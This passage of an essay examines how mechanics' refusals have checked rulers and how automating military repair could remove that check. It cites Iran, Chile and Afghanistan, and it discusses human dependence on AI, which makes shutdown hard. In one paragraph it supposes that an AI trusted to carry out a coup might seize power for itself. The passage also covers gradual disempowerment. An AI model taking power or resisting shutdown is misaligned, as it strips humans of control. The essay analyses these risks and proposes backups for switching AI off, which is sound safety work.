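In Iran, air force technicians joined the revolution against the Shah in February 1979 and fought his Imperial Guard at a base in Tehran. They contributed mainly by fighting and helping civilians get weapons, not by leaving aircraft unrepaired. The new government then lost its American maintenance contractors and official supply of American parts, but it kept some of its American fighter jets flying through eight years of war with Iraq, partly by stripping other aircraft for parts.

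In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, began refusing to repair jet engines for the Chilean air force, whose planes had bombed the presidential palace during the previous year's coup. The engines stayed at the factory for about four years, but General Pinochet's rule didn't depend on a few engines, and he remained in power until 1990.

The Afghan air force depended heavily on outside contractors to maintain its aircraft. When the United States withdrew them in 2021, many of the aircraft soon could not fly, which was one of many causes of the government's collapse that August. Washington had the leverage, rather than the mechanics, because it decided to withdraw them.

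Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often refusal works. But Kapp couldn't replace a whole country's workers, whereas Iran found other sources of parts. Autonomous weapons would make soldiers easier to replace, and repair robots would do the same for mechanics.

Needing fewer people would also change a ruler's bargaining with them, even while some mechanics were still needed. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on loyalty could offer $20,000 each to 50,000 soldiers, or $2 million each to 500 mechanics. But 500 people can organise a strike more easily, and each may be harder to replace. They may have less reason to strike, though, because a mechanic who changes a pump in a hangar may never learn what the drone did, while a soldier who faces a crowd can see what an order means.

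Mechanics' importance could also make them a target. Defense One argues that killing the people who maintain military robots will often hurt an army more than destroying the robots, because recruiting and training people is much harder than replacing machines. An army that feared such attacks would have a military reason to automate repair, even if its leaders were not trying to stop mechanics from refusing to work.

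Replacing people would create a different danger for the leader. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup might give it an easy opportunity to take power for itself.

### When people can't do without the machines

People can also lose control by becoming dependent on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation might keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system but find it very hard to do so because it has no other way to do the work. The outcome of a dispute then depends partly on which side can hold out longer. If driverless trucks can run for 50 days without mechanics, but the mechanics' town relies on those trucks for food and has only five days' supply, the mechanics will probably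 give in first.

Neglect could also harm people, even if no AI attacks them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if human customers account for a shrinking share of spending, businesses may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. They think economies and states have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour, so automation would remove one reason to do so.

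*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that independent backup systems, human expertise and tested procedures for switching over could make it less disruptive to turn an AI off. These preparations would also help during the period Cotra expects before full self-sufficiency, when nobody will be sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. Operators could run supervised tests to measure how long a power station keeps working if its staff leave the equipment alone, and how long the staff can keep it working with the AI switched off.
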